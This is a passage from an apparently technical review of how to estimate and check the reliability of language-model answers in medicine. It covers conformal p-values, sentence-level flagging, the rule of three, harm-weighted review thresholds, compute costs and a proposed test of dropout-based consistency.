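They sampled 20 answers to each question by random word choice and computed several measures of agreement, including word overlap and semantic entropy. A small model learned to predict from these whether an answer was right. For each new answer, the program then calculates

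p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration answers. If four wrong answers out of 499 score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/500, or 0.01. To decide which of m new answers to pass, the program sorts their p values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the permitted share of errors. It passes the k answers with the smallest values.

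In a test on chest X-ray reports, the share of wrong reports among those the method passed stayed within the chosen limit, and a few hundred labelled reports were enough to make it useful. But the guarantee covers only errors as the researchers defined them. A report counted as right if a labelling program found that it matched the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 items, so a report that missed a pneumothorax could still count as right.

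Another approach is to flag individual sentences for review. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate each sentence of a medical summary five times on whether the source text supported it. They averaged the ratings and set a threshold so that, on average, at most 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. The score comes from rating one summary repeatedly, and the method does not use dropout or generate several summaries.

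Across five kinds of document, the system flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Meeting the same limit by withholding whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them. Omissions required much more reading, because the system had to show the reviewer 26% to 72% of the source's sentences to meet a similar limit for missing information.

In a test on hospital stays, Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that withholding individual uncertain disease codes for review raised accuracy much more than withholding whole records. But F1 fell sharply once more than about 10% of codes were withheld, because poorly calibrated probabilities made the system withhold too many correct codes. The test used ordinary probabilities from one run.

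The calculation at the start of this section assumes that someone corrects every flagged error, which may not happen. In a trial of CARE with three clinicians and 75 reviews, either the clinicians or the system identified 79% of omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians working alone, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians edited false sentences at similar rates whether or not the system had flagged them.

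### How many passed answers to check

Before relying on a threshold, a hospital can check a sample of the answers that would have passed. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so if the hospital finds no errors among n sampled answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

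Finding no errors in about 300 passed answers therefore supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, while finding none in 30 supports a limit of only 10%. In the example at the start, about two-thirds of the answers pass, so the model would need to produce about 455 answers for 300 to pass. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Several answers about one patient provide less evidence than the same number about different patients.

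The studies of guarantees use the same reasoning. In some tests, Salem and colleagues saw no violations of their error limit in 500 trials, but they note that the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Bedi and colleagues needed at least 19 calibration documents to support a 15% limit on omissions, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a check of this kind. An automatic verifier had accepted 14,274 claims in answers about heart disease. An expert reviewed 100 of these claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts and found five wrong. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the estimated error rate was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 of the accepted claims.

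The expert found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second judge model disputed and in 2.2% of the randomly chosen ones, so disputed claims are a good place to start a review. But the published rates imply that only about 4% of the accepted claims were disputed, so checking every disputed claim would find roughly a third of the errors.

### Weighing errors by harm

The cardiology errors were all fairly small departures from the guidelines. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. An error rate gives such a mistake the same weight as a tenfold overdose.

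One way to take harm into account is to review an answer whenever

probability of an error × harm of the error > cost of a review

Suppose the burden of a review counts as 1 unit, the harm from a vague sentence as 5 and the harm from a wrong dose as 500. A clinician should then review a sentence if the chance that it is vague is above 20%, but a dose if the chance that it is wrong is above 0.2%. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to check about 1,500 doses that passed the consistency threshold, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate among such doses is below 0.2%. Until it has that evidence, it would be safer to have someone check every dose, whatever its consistency score.

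A good overall result can hide greater uncertainty about a particular type of error. If 300 passed answers contain no errors but only 60 of them mention a dose, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% for all passed answers but 5% for dosing errors in the answers that mention a dose.

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) treat all inaccuracies as equally important in their main analysis and propose weighting them by clinical significance in future work. Bedi and colleagues also leave this weighting to future work.

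*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes how a specialist can grade errors. Llama 3.1 70B gave 1,664 answers about patients' records, and an oncologist reviewed all 78 that an automatic grader had marked wrong. The oncologist also reviewed 38 cases in which the model was right on one wording of a question and wrong on another. At least 40 of the 78 wrong answers therefore stayed wrong when the wording changed. A severity grade is especially useful for such errors, since a consistency check would probably miss many of them.

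### The cost of repetition

Producing k answers takes about k times as much computation as producing one, with either dropout or temperature sampling. Comparing the answers takes further computation, particularly with an entailment model. Single-pass estimators, such as token probability, need only one answer and no comparison. Ermilova and colleagues combined 15 indicators from one run, based on token probabilities and the network's internal state, to predict whether an answer was right. Adding their new indicators to the usual ones helped most clearly on medical questions and on a programming task. The method needs access to the network and marked answers to train on.

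When a system sends many answers to clinicians, their time may cost more than the computation. Suppose the system generates four extra answers per question at a cent each, and a clinician takes two minutes to review an answer. The extra answers add $40 per 1,000 questions, while reviewing 340 answers takes more than 11 hours. If repetition reduced the share of right answers flagged from 30% to 25% without missing more errors, it would save 45 reviews, or an hour and a half. It would save no review time over a single-pass score that sorted the answers equally well.

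Long documents can cost more. Bedi and colleagues estimate $0.87 per document for the longest hospital records, mostly to judge how important each source sentence is.

### An adequate test of dropout-based consistency

The main question for a test is whether dropout exposes errors that sampling alone misses. The model should have had dropout in training, and the researchers should state the dropout rate, the layers and whether each answer keeps one mask. They should also confirm that two passes on the same text give different scores. Each question then needs four sets of answers:

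| Condition | Dropout | Choice of words | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer the doctor sees | Off | Most probable token | 1 |
| Sampling only | Off | Random, temperature 0.7 | 10 |
| Dropout only | On | Most probable token | 10 |
| Both | On | Random, temperature 0.7 | 10 |

Every score should predict whether the answer shown to the doctor is right. If researchers instead judged each condition on its own answers, dropout could look useful merely because it added errors that were easy to detect.

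The test also needs simple baselines, including token probability, stated confidence, answer length and type of question, which explained most of GPT-4o's gain in Wienholt's study. The researchers should test the similarity function separately on pairs of answers that differ only in a dose or a negation.

Clinicians should mark the answers and grade the severity of each error without seeing the consistency scores. An automatic judge may be a poor substitute. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge model labelled 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of clinicians labelled 6.7% unsafe. Testing a consistency score against that judge would mostly measure how well the score predicts the judge's false alarms. Human marking also needs checks. The same study excluded one physician's labels for another set of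 answers because the physician had labelled 87.8% unsafe and given nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90.

An AUROC estimate is less precise when there are few errors. An AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.06 with 100 wrong and 900 right answers, but about 0.15 with 13 wrong and 87 right. Dangerous errors are rarer still, so researchers may need to include more cases that are likely to produce them. The study of the judge model did this by including cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. These were chosen without the judge's verdicts, since using the verdicts would have biased the estimate of how many unsafe answers the judge caught.

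The researchers should choose the settings and threshold on one set of questions and test them on a separate set. Repeating the test at a second hospital, or with a later version of the model, would show whether the threshold still works after such a change. For recalibrated probabilities, they should report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) prefers measures like the Brier score to expected calibration error, which can make a constant, uninformative score look good.

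The main comparison should hold the number of reviews fixed, for example at 340 per 1,000 answers, and count the missed errors at each level of severity. Dropout would be worth the extra computation if adding it to sampling reduced the number of dangerous errors missed.
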